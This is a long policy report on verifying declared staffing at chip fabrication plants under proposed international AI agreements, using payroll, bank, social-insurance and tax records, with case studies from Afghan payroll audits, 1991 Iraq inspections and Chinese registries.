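# Verifying declared chip-plant staffing through payroll, social-insurance records and on-site headcounts

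## Why inspectors would check a chip plant's staff, and what a plant would declare

A fab, or fabrication plant, makes computer chips on thin discs of silicon called wafers. Machines coat a wafer with a layer of material, print a pattern on the layer with light, etch part of it away, and repeat the process with another layer. An advanced chip takes hundreds of these steps over weeks or months. The work is done in cleanrooms, since a speck of dust can ruin a chip. The machines are too expensive to leave idle, so fabs run day and night.

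Fabs are relevant to arms control because several groups of researchers have proposed that governments limit the development of artificial intelligence (AI) by treaty and verify the limits by tracking chips. One of the most detailed drafts is in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit. In their draft, the United States and China lead a coalition that bans training runs (the computations that produce an AI model) above a fixed size. Because chips can be counted and computations are hard to observe from outside, the draft requires any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a facility that the state has reported and that inspectors monitor.

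Such a count becomes out of date as soon as new chips arrive from an unmonitored source. Article VI of the draft therefore places chip production under monitoring from fabrication onwards, halts production at any plant that cannot feasibly be monitored, and lets the coalition's governing council cap yearly output. One stated aim is that "unmonitored supply chains are not established". No such agreement is in force, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for one does not yet exist.

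A state might open its known fabs to inspection and build another in secret. In this report, a declared plant is a fab that the state has reported and opened, the host state is the state being inspected, and the inspectorate is the international or foreign body that does the checking. The inspectorate would have good reasons to begin with machines and buildings. Scher and colleagues write that the Taiwanese firm TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips, that probably only two or three plants support the process behind most AI chips, and that a single company, ASML, builds the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest patterns. They concede that China has its own emerging supply chain. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) judge that tracking such bottlenecks would probably make it feasible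 to prevent covert chip production for years.

Checking staff as well could help because a fab is hard to get working even after the machines are installed. At a new plant, a large share of the early chips fail, and engineers have to find out which of many settings is at fault. People who have done this before know where to look, and much of what they know isn't in any manual. Scher and Thiergart estimate that hundreds to thousands of experts are able to contribute to frontier AI development, chip design or chip fabrication, and think a state would find it very difficult to build state-of-the-art chip production at home without them. They suggest that an agreement could include measures to confirm that these people are not working on covert projects. In a country with a chip industry, most people who know fabrication already have jobs, many of them at plants the state would have to declare.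 Staffing a secret fab quickly would mean taking people from those jobs, and inspectors might notice the vacancies.

This reasoning has limits. A patient state could train beginners, bring engineers home from abroad, or accept an older process and a high share of failed chips. Scher and Thiergart also worry that highly capable AI systems might open up other ways of making chips. A staffing check is therefore much more useful for detecting a secret fab built in a hurry than one planned over ten years.

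### What the existing proposals would have inspectors do

Scher and Thiergart list fab inspections as a separate method in their catalogue of verification methods. Inspectors would check that a plant builds the agreed control features into its chips, has the manufacturing capacity it claims, and makes and ships nothing without authorisation. They would use site visits, cameras, employee interviews and inventory audits. Scher and Thiergart rate the method as highly feasible and ready in under a year, but they assume political will on the scale of the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, and they say they have low confidence in most of their estimates. Only the interviews deal with the workforce, and they provide little information about employees who are not interviewed.

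*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent layers of verification, three of which depend on personnel: whistleblower programmes, interviews, and the work of national intelligence agencies. The paper covers how states use AI chips in data centres, not how the chips are made, so its scheme applies to fabs only by analogy. It acknowledges the weakness of the three personnel layers. Interviews work to the extent that accomplices cannot lie undetected, and whistleblowing depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they remain.

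The most recent of these plans is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments act together to delay superintelligence until 2040. The project offers it as a recommendation, not a forecast. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an Astral Codex Ten essay by a contributor writing for himself, summarises the part on chips. The two governments order the few factories able to make AI chips to sell only to licensed customers, and each side sends auditors into the factories to check that new chips go to data centres both can inspect. According to the essay, the project's forecasters expect the two states to locate 98.5 percent of existing chips, and much of the plan's timetable depends on what a cheat could do with the other 1.5 percent. A secret fab would add to that hidden stock every month it ran.

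Article VI of the draft treaty leaves the methods of monitoring to an annex not yet written. The precedents cited for the article all concern goods and equipment. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, for example, inspectors could weigh, and in some cases X-ray, large vehicles leaving a missile plant.

None of these provisions includes an audit of a plant's payroll or of the social-insurance registry, the official record of who is insured for pension, health, unemployment or work injury and through which employer. In the proposals, employees are mainly sources of information, and nobody has the task of accounting for them one by one, as inspectors would account for chips.

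Checking a plant's declared staff against payroll records and on-site headcounts can give inspectors positive evidence that people work where the state says they do, without relying on a whistleblower. Scher and Thiergart find a covert chip supply chain so hard to build that international rules and whistleblower programmes may be enough to detect one. If they are right, a staffing audit adds little. But when no whistleblower comes forward, inspectors can't tell whether there is nothing to report or whether staff are silent out of loyalty or fear. An audit would also improve interviews, because inspectors with a full staff list could choose interviewees at random and ask about anyone who failed to appear. However, the host state may keep, or be able to alter, many of the records the audit would use.

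### The declared staff list

The audit tests the declared staff list, in which the host state names everyone it says works at a declared plant. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues has a close counterpart for hardware. It would require each state to hand over a register of its chip clusters within 120 days, with location, type, quantity and serial numbers where available, and to update it at least every 90 days. The staff list could follow the same schedule. A workable list needs six fields.

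| Field | What the plant enters | What inspectors can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Full name, date of birth, national identity or passport number, photograph | Tell apart people who share a name; find the same person in other records |
| Legal employer | Name and registration number of the firm that signs the contract and pays the wage | Ask the right firm for its payroll |
| Job | Process area and grade, such as "senior etch engineer" | Pick out the people whom a secret fab would want |
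| Shift | Day staff, or the letter of a rotating crew | Know when to expect the person on site |
| Start date | First day at this plant and, for leavers, the last | Know which months should show wages; follow turnover |
| Work site | Address and building and, for anyone lent out, the receiving site | Know where to look |

The job field should be more precise than a plant might volunteer. A secret fab can hire guards and cooks anywhere, but it lacks people who have run a lithography bay or brought up a new process, and they may be a small part of a plant's staff. If the list describes half the plant as "engineer" or "technician", a state could move its thirty best process engineers to a secret fab and replace them with thirty graduates without changing any total on the list.

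Dates matter because staff come and go for innocent reasons. If a tenth of a plant's 3,000 staff left each year, about 75 would leave between one quarterly list and the next. Each could have retired, joined a competitor or transferred to a site unknown to the inspectorate. A list of only current staff would drop these people just when inspectors needed to know where they had gone, so leavers should stay on it with their last day and, if the plant knows it, their next employer. The treaty draft has a related gap, because monitoring of a chip plant ends once the coalition has overseen its closure or conversion to the coalition's satisfaction, and the plant's experienced staff are then free to go anywhere.

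### The people inside a fab

A single company rarely employs everyone in a fab. This is the main practical complication for an auditor, because each group of workers appears in a different employer's records.

Direct employees have a contract with the company that runs the plant. They include most of the process engineers, equipment technicians and operators, along with managers and office staff. Their wages should appear on one payroll, which makes them the easiest group to check.

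Under labour dispatch, dispatched workers do their jobs at the plant, but their legal employer is an agency, which signs their contracts, pays their wages and usually makes their insurance contributions. An inspector who compared the plant's own payroll with a headcount would find fewer names than people and might wrongly suspect the plant of hiding staff.

Equipment vendors' engineers install, repair and tune the machines their companies build. Some work at one fab every day for years, and others travel between customers. They deserve particular attention because a secret fab running complex machines would need people with their skills, and because they have a routine reason to be away from a declared plant. If the vendor is a foreign company, the host state may be unable to alter its payroll and travel records to match the declaration, which would make them independent records. Inspectors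 would not have this advantage if the state buys its machines from domestic makers.

A parent company or sister plant may also lend a plant a team for some months to help start a production line, and keep paying them itself. A declared plant could likewise lend forty engineers to an affiliate that attracts little attention, keep them on its payroll with their social-insurance contributions up to date, and have accurate paperwork for each of them. The work-site field therefore has to name the receiving site, and the inspectorate needs the right to go there.

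The declaration also needs a rule for who counts as working at the plant. It should list canteen staff, cleaners and guards, since inspectors will include them in a headcount. Delivery drivers and construction crews fit better in a separate register of visitors. A vendor's engineer who divides the week between two fabs should appear on both plants' lists, with a note explaining the arrangement, or inspectors will count one person as filling two posts.

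From here on, the example is an invented plant with 3,000 people on its declared staff list. For simplicity, it neither borrows nor lends staff.

| By legal employer | People | By working time | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company that runs the plant | 2,300 | Day staff | 1,200 |
| Dispatch agencies | 400 | Four rotating crews of 450 | 1,800 |
| Equipment vendors | 300 | | |
| Total | 3,000 | Total | 3,000 |

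Real fabs vary in size, and the example plant's figures are only meant to illustrate the arithmetic. They show how much a simple comparison of the staff list with the operating company's payroll can mislead. Even if everything is in order, that payroll contains only 2,300 of the names on the list. The other 700 people, nearly a quarter of the list, are on other employers' payrolls.

### How the list and the workforce can differ

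A name on the staff list may belong to someone who does not exist, or to a real person who draws a wage but does no work, such as a manager's cousin. Auditors call both ghost employees. The motive is usually money, with someone either pocketing the invented person's pay or doing the idle one a favour. A host state with a secret fab has no need to steal wages from its own plant, so most ghosts would be a nuisance to inspectors, a fraud they find while looking for something else.

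Ghost workers are more than a nuisance when they hide the departure of real staff. Suppose the example plant loses 100 engineers to a secret site and removes them from its staff list. The total falls to 2,900 while output stays the same or drops, and inspectors may ask why. If the plant replaces them with 100 invented names, the total stays the same. Finding a ghost isn't enough to show whether it hides a departure, so inspectors should also check what job the ghost supposedly holds and who held it before. Five invented cleaners on one agency's books look like theft, but the host state should have to explain five invented etch engineers who were all added within a month of five real ones leaving.

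A diverted employee is a real person listed at a declared plant who works somewhere else. Of the possible mismatches, this one matters most for detecting a secret fab that draws staff from declared plants. It is harder to find than a ghost because the person has a birth certificate, a career and a bank account. The wages and contributions are also genuine, so an inspector who examined only the payroll and the registry would find nothing wrong. The sign of diversion is the person's continued absence from the plant. A state could try to hide that absence by sending a stand-in through the gate, which is one reason to include photographs on the list and ask people about their work.

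Suppose a secret fab needed 150 experienced people. If they all came from the example plant of 3,000, 5 percent of its staff list would be false, and a whole department might be visibly short of staff. If they came evenly from ten plants of the same size, each would lose 15 people, or half of one percent, which is fewer than are on holiday or off sick on any ordinary day. An inspectorate with access to every declared plant in the country is therefore in a much better position than one that sees a single plant, provided that it compares results across plants and looks at the scarce jobs separately.

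The remaining mismatch is the undeclared worker, someone who works in chipmaking but is on no declared staff list. Some undeclared workers may be inside a declared plant. An agency might have left them unregistered to save on contributions, which breaks labour law but perhaps nothing else. The plant might also be producing more than it has reported, which would breach an agreement that capped output even if there were no secret fab.

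The undeclared workers who matter most would be in the secret fab itself, and a check of declared plants is least able to detect them. Employees diverted from a declared plant leave a false entry on its staff list. There is no such entry for a retired engineer who goes back to work, a graduate who never joined a declared plant, a specialist who returns from abroad, or an engineer who resigned before the first list was due. A state that saw the agreement coming could have used the entire negotiating period to arrange such resignations.

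## Payroll and bank records

Each month an employer works out what it owes each person, a bank moves the money, the tax office receives what the employer has withheld, and accountants book the total as a cost. An auditor can trace wages through these records and find where the figures disagree. Companies and governments use such audits mainly to detect theft. At a declared plant, an inspectorate could use the same procedure to learn, with fair confidence, whether the people on the staff list exist and receive a wage, but it would learn much less about whether they still work there.

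### Following the wages

The audit begins with the payroll register, a monthly table of each employee's gross pay, deductions and net pay. Inspectors compare it with the declared staff list, looking for names that appear in only one of the two. Someone who appears only on the staff list may be a fictitious employee the plant added to hide a vacancy, or a real person whom another firm pays. Someone who appears only in the register may be an undeclared worker, or a former employee whom nobody removed from the payroll.

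At the example plant, inspectors would look for 2,300 names in the operating company's register, then ask the dispatch agencies for 400 more and the equipment vendors for 300. Even an honest plant's records will not match exactly. If a tenth of the 2,300 direct employees leave each year and the company replaces them, about 19 people leave in a typical month. The register for that month would have about 2,319 names, while a staff list drawn up on the last day would have 2,300. The leaving dates on the staff list should account for all 19. A few unexplained names would be normal, and inspectors would ask about each one.

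Inspectors next compare the register with the bank payment file, which tells the employer's bank how much to send to each account. Each person's net pay in the register should match the payment in the file. This check catches people who appear in the register but receive nothing, payments that differ from the registered amount, and wages for several people that go to a single account. Inspectors should get the file from the bank, since the plant could edit its own copy. If the bank is in the host state, this gives some protection against falsification by a plant manager, but less against falsification by the host state.

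Inspectors then add up the income tax withheld according to the register and compare the total with what the employer paid to the tax office. They can also recalculate the tax for a sample of people from their gross pay. The totals will disagree if someone added a hundred invented names to the register shortly before an inspection and forgot to pay the tax on them. A careful fraudster will pay that tax as a cost of the fraud, and a host state can pay it at no net cost because the money returns to its treasury. A separate check of the official registries tests whether the tax office's files on individuals agree with the register.

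Finally, the year's payroll registers should add up to the wage cost in the company's accounts, after inspectors allow for the employer's own contributions and for bonuses earned in one year and paid in the next. A large gap can reveal a second payroll that the plant has not shown to inspectors. This total excludes dispatched workers and vendors' engineers, whose cost appears under purchased services or in maintenance contracts, so inspectors need those contracts too.

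If a plant has lent out engineers and kept its paperwork in order, the accounts are also the most likely place to detect it. A company that lends forty engineers to an affiliate would normally bill the affiliate for their wages, and the bill would appear as income or as a reduction in wage costs. If it sends no bill, outside shareholders might question why it is paying forty people to work for another company, but a state-owned plant has no such shareholders.

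Unbilled diversions leave no gap. If 15 of the 2,300 direct employees have gone to a secret fab while the company goes on paying them, the plant still passes every step. They are on the staff list and in the register, the bank pays them, the company withholds their tax, and their wages are part of the total in the accounts.

### The usual tests for ghosts

Auditors also search the register directly for employees who appear to be invented. Most of their tests rely on fraudsters taking shortcuts. Someone who steals five salaries may not have five bank accounts, so auditors sort the payment file by account number and look for repeats. They also sort by identity number to find employees who share one, and check the numbers against the national format to find any that cannot be genuine.

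Other tests look for signs of an ordinary working life. Real employees have pension contributions, loan repayments and union dues deducted from their wages. They take holidays and sick leave, work overtime and, if they are on rotating crews, earn a shift premium, which is extra pay for nights or weekends. A ghost employee tends to have none of this, because every deduction reduces what the thief collects, and overtime usually requires approval from a supervisor, who would have to be an accomplice.

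All these signs have innocent explanations. A married couple may both work at the plant and share an account. A clerk may mistype a number. The example plant's 1,200 day staff, 40 percent of the list, would never earn a shift premium. One sign therefore means little, so auditors look for people with several. Suppose that 40 percent of staff earn no premium, 10 percent have no voluntary deductions and 5 percent took no leave in the past six months. If these traits were unrelated, only 0.2 percent of the staff, or six people out of 3,000, would have all three. The number would be higher because the traits go together in some people, such as a graduate who joined the day staff in the spring, but it would still be small enough for inspectors to ask to meet them all.

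### What the Afghan payroll audits found

The United States spent years trying to remove ghost employees from Afghanistan's payroll. The Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction (SIGAR), an American government watchdog, examined the army's records in *Afghan National Army* (2015). By then the United States had provided more than $2.3 billion for army salaries and incentives since 2009, and the NATO mission had reported 169,203 personnel in January 2015. The audit's subtitle refers to "minimal oversight of personnel and payroll data". A companion audit covered the police. According to emptywheel's blog post *SIGAR Finds Huge Problems With $300 Million Afghan National Police Payroll*, nearly 20 percent of the police received their pay in cash from an agent appointed by the interior ministry. For those police, an auditor had no payments into individual accounts to compare with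 the register.

Nobody had a reliable count of ghost soldiers and police, so officials relied on estimates. In 2016 SIGAR repeated a claim by Helmand province's new police chief that 40 to 50 percent of the roughly 26,000 soldiers and police assigned there were ghosts. The figure was his impression, and no auditor had tested it.

The main remedy was the Afghan Personnel and Pay System (APPS), a database meant to tie each salary to a person whose identity had been confirmed biometrically, for example by fingerprint. In 2019 the reported strength of the security forces fell by 41,777 people in a year, or 13 percent, from 314,242 to 272,465. The Washington Times (2019) explained that the forces had also changed their method of counting, from the number of personnel whom units reported on hand to the number enrolled in the pay system. Stars and Stripes reported that the new count included only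 people with a biometric validation. On that basis the police had nearly 25,000 fewer personnel than in the previous quarter, and the army and air force 9,554 fewer. Task & Purpose, an American military news site, later wrote that the new system had purged 42,000 non-existent soldiers, but because the method of counting changed, the fall does not establish that these soldiers did not exist.

The new total would have left out any real policeman in a remote post who had not yet given his fingerprints, along with the invented ones. To find out how many of the 41,777 were invented, someone would have had to trace the missing names and count how many were restored after enrolling. Any inspectorate that removes names from a staff list after a failed check should keep such a count, because it is the best measure of how often real staff fail the check.

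APPS also had faults. After the DOD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Planning for and Implementation of the Afghan Personnel* (2019), the American-led command responsible for the system agreed to audit its biometric numbers and to check personnel records by sampling and physical inspection. The office also wanted the command to complete the links between APPS and the Afghan biometric and financial systems. In 2022 SIGAR found that the command had not enforced the contract that required those links.

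Gluck (2022), in *SIGAR Releases Audit Report on Defense Department Payments*, summarises the finding that between fiscal year 2019 and May 2021 the Pentagon paid $232 million for suspicious units, for accounting codes that did not exist, or for salaries that never reached the bank accounts of defence ministry personnel. Officials had calculated these payments outside APPS. Comparing the register with the bank payments would have exposed the undelivered salaries, and comparing it with the accounts would have exposed the false codes. The Daily Caller News Foundation, reporting on the same audit, counted more than 7,000 duplicate identity numbers and 1,009 invalid ones inside APPS. Some of these faulty records may be typing errors, and the number of ghost personnel among them is unknown.

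A SIGAR investigation in Afghanistan found former police officers who were still drawing pay after they had resigned or lost their jobs, according to Stars and Stripes. This is perhaps the most useful Afghan finding for a fab inspectorate, because these were real people with real fingerprints. A biometric system can confirm that such a person exists and once enrolled, but not that he came to work this month.

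### How far the results carry over to a fab

A fab is in one respect much easier to audit than the Afghan forces, which were at war and had heavy turnover and posts scattered across the country. The example plant has 3,000 people at one site, and nearly all of them would have a contract and a bank account. Its records should contain far fewer innocent errors, so each unexplained mismatch deserves more attention than one in the Afghan records did.

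The more important difference between ordinary ghost workers and diverted fab engineers is motive. Ghost workers are usually used to steal from whoever pays the wages, so the payer wants the thief caught. Even so, the United States was paying the Afghan salaries and had a contract entitling it to linked records, and the links were left unfinished. When a fab engineer is diverted, the payer may be part of the scheme. If the host state wants the record to look right and the company is content to keep paying, nobody involved has lost money or has a reason to complain.

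| Test | Invented employee | Diverted engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Bank account | Often shared with another name | Personal and genuine |
| Identity number | May be a duplicate or invalid | Valid |
| Deductions | Few or none | Normal |
| Leave | Often none | Normal, if the plant keeps recording it |
| Shift premium and overtime | Usually none | Stop, unless someone fakes them |
| Site allowances | Usually none | May stop or change |
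| Expense claims | None | May stop, or point to another town |

The tests in the last three rows can still work because this part of a person's pay depends on where and when they worked. Anyone hiding a diversion has to keep inventing the details.

If the example plant's four rotating crews share 730 twelve-hour shifts a year, each crew works about 182. If half of those are nights, a technician should earn the shift premium for about 91 nights a year, or between seven and eight a month. The actual number would vary, with fewer nights in a month with a holiday and more in a month when a colleague was ill. Payroll software commonly takes the number from the attendance system, so when a technician leaves for a secret fab, the premium drops to zero unless somebody enters the nights by hand. Inspectors can ask for the log of manual changes and look for people whose premium never varies, since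 a clerk who is making up the figures will probably enter the same one every month.

Some employers pay a flat shift allowance whatever the month's roster, and the test doesn't work for their staff. It also doesn't work for day staff, which is a serious weakness because many of the senior process engineers a secret fab would need are likely to work days on a fixed salary.

Staff who work at a secret site but stay on the plant's payroll may be easier to detect through their colleagues' overtime. Suppose a group of 20 etch engineers and technicians loses five people to a secret site and all 20 stay on the payroll. The other 15 must each do a third more work, or the work will slip. If they are entitled to overtime pay they will claim it, and the plant will find it hard to refuse without giving 15 people a grievance. A rise in overtime with no rise in headcount or output is therefore worth asking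 about, though the cause could be a difficult new product or a bad winter for flu. The method works only if the losses are concentrated, because 15 people missing from many departments would make no visible difference.

Site allowances are payments for working in a particular place, such as a housing supplement, a bus pass or a bonus for cleanroom work. An engineer who moves to a remote secret plant may lose the allowances attached to the old job and would expect some reward for moving. A careful state would keep paying the old allowances and pay the reward through a different body. The declared plant's payment file would contain no sign of the second income. Inspectors could find it only in the engineer's bank account, which few states would agree to open to them.

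Expense claims are useful because they are less tidy than payroll records. Each has a date and a place, and often a receipt from an airline or hotel unaware of any scheme to mislead inspectors. If a dozen lithography engineers from two declared plants all claimed for hotels in a town with no declared plant, inspectors would have a reason to search there. It can also be informative when claims stop, for instance when an engineer who visited the same supplier every month for three years no longer does. Claims by a foreign vendor's engineers would be even better evidence because they are independent records.

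All of these tests work better with older records. An inspectorate that obtained registers from two or three years before the agreement could see how each person's pay normally varied and look for the month when the pattern changed. Old records are also harder to falsify than new ones, because banks, tax offices and outside accountants already hold copies of the old figures. If the state moved its people before the earliest register, inspectors will see no change.

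Payroll tests therefore have a reasonable chance of finding a careless diversion, or one that the plant's managers arranged without telling the payroll office. They are unlikely to detect diversion by a state that selects salaried day staff, spreads the losses thinly and pays any extras from another source. To catch diversion of this kind, inspectors would have to check attendance itself, partly through unannounced visits.

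### The payrolls seized in Baghdad

Inspectors have once seized the payroll of a secret weapons programme. After the Gulf War of 1991, the United Nations Security Council required Iraq to declare its nuclear material and facilities, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sent teams to check. David Kay led the sixth team to Baghdad that September. *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program*, which Kay and his fellow inspector Davis published in 1992, says the team was sent to recover the design, procurement and personnel records of the weapons programme, code-named Petrochemical-3. The programme's staff had been moving their papers since inspections began, and almost every site that earlier teams visited had been cleared of documents.

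On 23 September the team entered a design centre at dawn and found reports on the design of an implosion bomb. Iraqi officials took most of the papers back by force and kept them for about six hours. Iraq later said it had used the time to catalogue the reports and remove everything from the group that worked on the weapon itself, according to a 1997 IAEA report quoted by the Federation of American Scientists.

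The next day the team searched another set of buildings, across the street from hotels where inspectors had stayed for months, and found procurement and personnel records. This time the inspectors refused to hand anything over, and Iraqi guards held them in the car park for four days, until the two sides agreed that both could have copies. The team left with over 700 rolls of film, 19 hours of video and 25,000 pages, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. Concedes Inspectors Relayed Iraqi Nuclear Data to Washington* (1991). Davis and Kay put the material sent to Vienna for analysis at about 70,000 pages.

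There is good evidence that the haul included staff records. Besides the account by Davis and Kay, the United Nations' catalogue entry for the *Letter dated 24 September 1991 from the Permanent Representative of Iraq* records Iraq's objection that inspectors had exceeded their mandate by photocopying the personal files of industrial and metallurgical personnel. Thorne (1992), a former member of the IAEA team that planned the inspections, writes in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* that the payrolls and organisation charts showed a large, well-organised and well-funded programme. Kay, speaking from the car park, said the material identified the senior people who ran it, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Dogged Nuclear Inspectors in Global Spotlight*.

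It is less clear how much the payrolls contributed to estimates of the programme's size. In early October Kay told reporters that more than 5,000 people had been involved, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iraq Nearly Had Own A-Bomb, U.N. Finds* (1991). Davis and Kay later estimated 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers, citing Kay's testimony to the American Senate that October. They do not derive this estimate from the payrolls. The two figures may count different things, since a count could cover only the programme's designers or everyone who made parts for it.

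The case supports the general point that a large secret programme produces staff records, because it has to pay people and keep track of them. Those records were valuable because nobody had written them for inspectors, whereas the host state knows that inspectors will read a declared plant's payroll. The access was also exceptional. Iraq had just lost a war, the team was acting on intelligence about where to look, and the Security Council threatened enforcement. A fab inspectorate working under a negotiated treaty could hardly count on seizing a secret plant's files, and if it knew which building to search, it would already have found the plant, which matters most.

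Iraq also shows that staff can work on a secret programme without leaving a declared site. Davis and Kay write that in the early 1980s the Iraqis built several generations of uranium-enrichment equipment at Tuwaitha, their declared research centre, while IAEA inspectors were visiting the reactors there. An auditor who compared Tuwaitha's payroll with the people at their desks could have found everyone present and correctly paid. Engineers at a declared fab could likewise prepare process recipes for a secret one from their usual desks, with no change in their pay.

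## Social-insurance, pension and tax registries

An employer who wants to mislead inspectors can falsify its own payroll records. A social-insurance registry gives inspectors a second list of the same people, held by a public agency. The employer still supplies the entries, but it has to pay contributions for each one, and workers may notice a missing entry when they claim a pension or see a doctor. The registry can confirm which firm employs the people on a declared staff list, but like the payroll, it is a poor guide to where they work, because few countries require employers to report each person's workplace.

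### How a worker enters a registry

When a firm hires someone, it gives the social-insurance agency the person's name, identity number, start date and wage. It then pays contributions every month or quarter for each current employee. It also withholds income tax from the same wages and reports the amounts to the tax office, in some countries on the same form. When the person leaves, the firm reports the last day. Confidentiality laws normally close these files to outsiders, but an inspectorate with access could use them to reconstruct most of an engineer's career.

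The employer named in the file is the legal employer. If a company runs two fabs and a sales office, its engineers may all have the same employer number wherever they work. Some countries give each establishment its own number, but the agency usually relies on the employer to assign people to the right one.

| | Who reports, and when | What the entry tells inspectors about location | Useful feature |
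|---|---|---|---|
| China | Employer, within 30 days of hiring, then monthly | Legal employer and city of enrolment | Companies publish insured headcounts once a year |
| Taiwan | Employer, on the day work starts | Legal employer; a factory can have its own insurance number | Exact dates of joining and leaving |
| South Korea | Employer, within weeks of hiring, then monthly | Registered workplace, which may cover several sites | The pension service publishes monthly headcounts by workplace |
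| United States | Employer, quarterly to the state and yearly to the federal government | Legal employer; most states do not record the site for each worker | State files list each worker's quarterly wages |
| Netherlands | Employer, monthly or every four weeks | Legal employer | One return serves both tax and social insurance |

A foreign registry can serve as an independent record for some equipment vendors' engineers. A Dutch company that posts an engineer to a fab abroad may keep him in the Dutch system. He may then be legally absent from the host state's pension registry, since many countries have agreements that exempt posted workers from paying contributions in both countries. Foreign registries don't help when the vendor hires local engineers through a local subsidiary, because those engineers are recorded in the host state's registry.

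### China's registries and published headcounts

Chinese employers enrol their staff in pension, medical, unemployment, work-injury and maternity insurance. The government now collects maternity and medical contributions together, but people still speak of five branches. Employers and workers share the cost of pension, medical and unemployment insurance, while employers alone pay for work-injury insurance. Employers and workers also pay into a housing fund, which workers can borrow or withdraw from to buy a home.

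Local social-insurance agencies in China used to collect many of the contributions. In 2018 the government decided to move collection to the tax authorities, and it phased in the change over the following years. The tax office now receives both the contributions and the income tax that an employer withholds, so it can compare the wages behind the two. Separate municipal centres run the housing fund. An inspector could compare the social-insurance, income-tax and housing-fund records to catch a plant that had added people to one set but not the others. The Chinese state controls all three, however, so agreement among them would not rule out a scheme directed by the state.

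Workers can check some of the entries too. The tax authority's phone app shows users which companies have reported paying them, and they can dispute reports from companies they have never worked for. A plant that used strangers' identity numbers to create ghost employees would risk one of those strangers noticing.

Inspectors could begin with public data before gaining access to any of these files. Every Chinese company has to file an annual report for the previous year with the market regulator between January and June. The report gives the number of people the company insured under each branch of social insurance. The regulator publishes those numbers online, although the company may keep its total number of employees private. A figure for December 2025 could appear as late as June 2026 and remain the latest available for another year.

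The number of people a plant insures can differ between branches of social insurance. A retired engineer who returns to work can't join the pension scheme as an ordinary employee, but some localities let the plant cover him for work injury. A plant with many such people would have more of its staff insured for work injury than for pensions, and inspectors who looked only at the pension figure would undercount them.

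SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, illustrates the work needed to compare these numbers with a company's reported workforce. The parent company, registered in the Cayman Islands, reports one employee total for the whole group. Its fabs in Shanghai, Beijing, Tianjin and Shenzhen belong to Chinese subsidiaries, each of which files its own insured headcount. An analyst would have to add up the subsidiaries' figures for the same date, then allow for staff abroad and people insured through agencies. A sum close to the group's total would offer some reassurance that SMIC had not invented thousands of employees. It would reveal little about any particular fab, because a subsidiary can run several fabs and also employ office staff.

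Published headcounts might be more useful for following transfers between companies. In July 2026, Potkin reported in *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools, source says* that, according to a Reuters source, a little-known state-owned company called Aishengna was leading production of Chinese lithography machines after absorbing teams from two other firms. Corporate and recruitment records showed that Aishengna shared a Shanghai address with one of the two. If the engineers formally changed employer, Aishengna's insured headcount should have risen and the other firms' counts should have fallen, unless they hired replacements. But the engineers could also have moved to Aishengna's projects while their old firms went on insuring them, in which case the filings would show no transfer. Without a source like the reporter's to point to Aishengna, an analyst would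 have to find it among millions of filings.

### Why an honest plant's records would disagree

Some Chinese employers leave people out of the system or insure them on less than their real wage, because contributions add substantially to labour costs. In recent years, surveys by the human-resources firm 51Shebao have repeatedly found that fewer than a third of participating companies pay contributions on employees' full wages. The exact share is uncertain because companies choose whether to take part. The surveys measure underpayment rather than missing names. An engineer whose employer declares half his salary is still in the registry, so inspectors checking only for enrolment would find him.

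Workers sometimes agree to go without social insurance in return for higher take-home pay. In August 2025 China's Supreme People's Court issued an interpretation of labour law, effective 1 September, that declared such agreements void. A worker whose employer has not paid contributions can resign for that reason and claim severance pay, even if he signed a waiver. This gives employees more reason to complain and employers more reason to enrol them. Fewer workers at Chinese plants should therefore be missing from the records, and inspectors could reasonably ask more questions about those who still are. A large fab is also more likely to comply than a small restaurant, since it has a personnel department and probably outside auditors.

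Other people are registered under an unexpected employer or in an unexpected place. An engineer who works in Wuhan but wants to buy a flat in Shanghai may need a record of contributions in Shanghai, so an agency there enrols him as if it employed him. The practice is often unlawful but has nothing to do with secret fabs. Headquarters staff cause the opposite problem, because they are registered under the company that runs the plant but never work at the plant.

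China's rules generally limit dispatched workers to 10 percent of a company's workforce, counting both its own employees and the dispatched workers. The example plant, with 400 dispatched workers out of 2,700, is at almost 15 percent. A Chinese plant in that position would have a motive to reclassify some of them as employees of an outside contractor, and inspectors might mistake this evasion of labour law for an attempt to hide workers.

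Suppose inspectors look up the operating company of the example plant in the registry, where they expect to find its 2,300 direct employees. With invented but plausible numbers, they might find this:

| | Names |
|---|---|
| Direct employees on the declared staff list | 2,300 |
| Staff enrolled through an agency in another city | −60 |
| Rehired retirees without pension insurance | −40 |
| Recruits the plant has not yet enrolled | −19 |
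| Headquarters and sales staff who work elsewhere | +150 |
| Names in the pension registry under the company | 2,331 |

The total is off by only 31, or 1.3 percent, yet 269 names fail to match. Inspectors who compared only the totals would be satisfied too easily. Treating every unmatched name as suspicious, however, would lead to 269 investigations at an honest plant. Inspectors need a reason for each name, and most of the reasons are easy to document. For example, the agency in the other city has a contract and receipts, and the retirees draw pensions.

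As with the payroll, the table would be exactly the same if 15 of the direct employees were really at a secret fab.

### Why employers usually report truthfully

Tax researchers have good evidence that employers' reports are accurate in ordinary circumstances. In an experiment published in 2011, Henrik Kleven and colleagues worked with the Danish tax authority, which selected more than 40,000 taxpayers and thoroughly audited a random half of them. The auditors found almost no evasion on income that an employer, bank or other third party had reported, but a great deal on income that only the taxpayer reported. The year after the audits, the authority sent some taxpayers letters threatening another audit. Recipients declared more self-reported income, but the letters had no effect on income reported by third parties, presumably because there was little to correct.

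The experiment is limited as evidence about staffing at a fab. Auditors may miss cash wages that leave no trace, and Denmark has an unusually capable tax administration. The study also measured whether people declared their income and did not check whether employees worked at the sites their employers named. It supports the narrower claim that a large employer's wage reports are usually accurate when the authorities want accurate reports.

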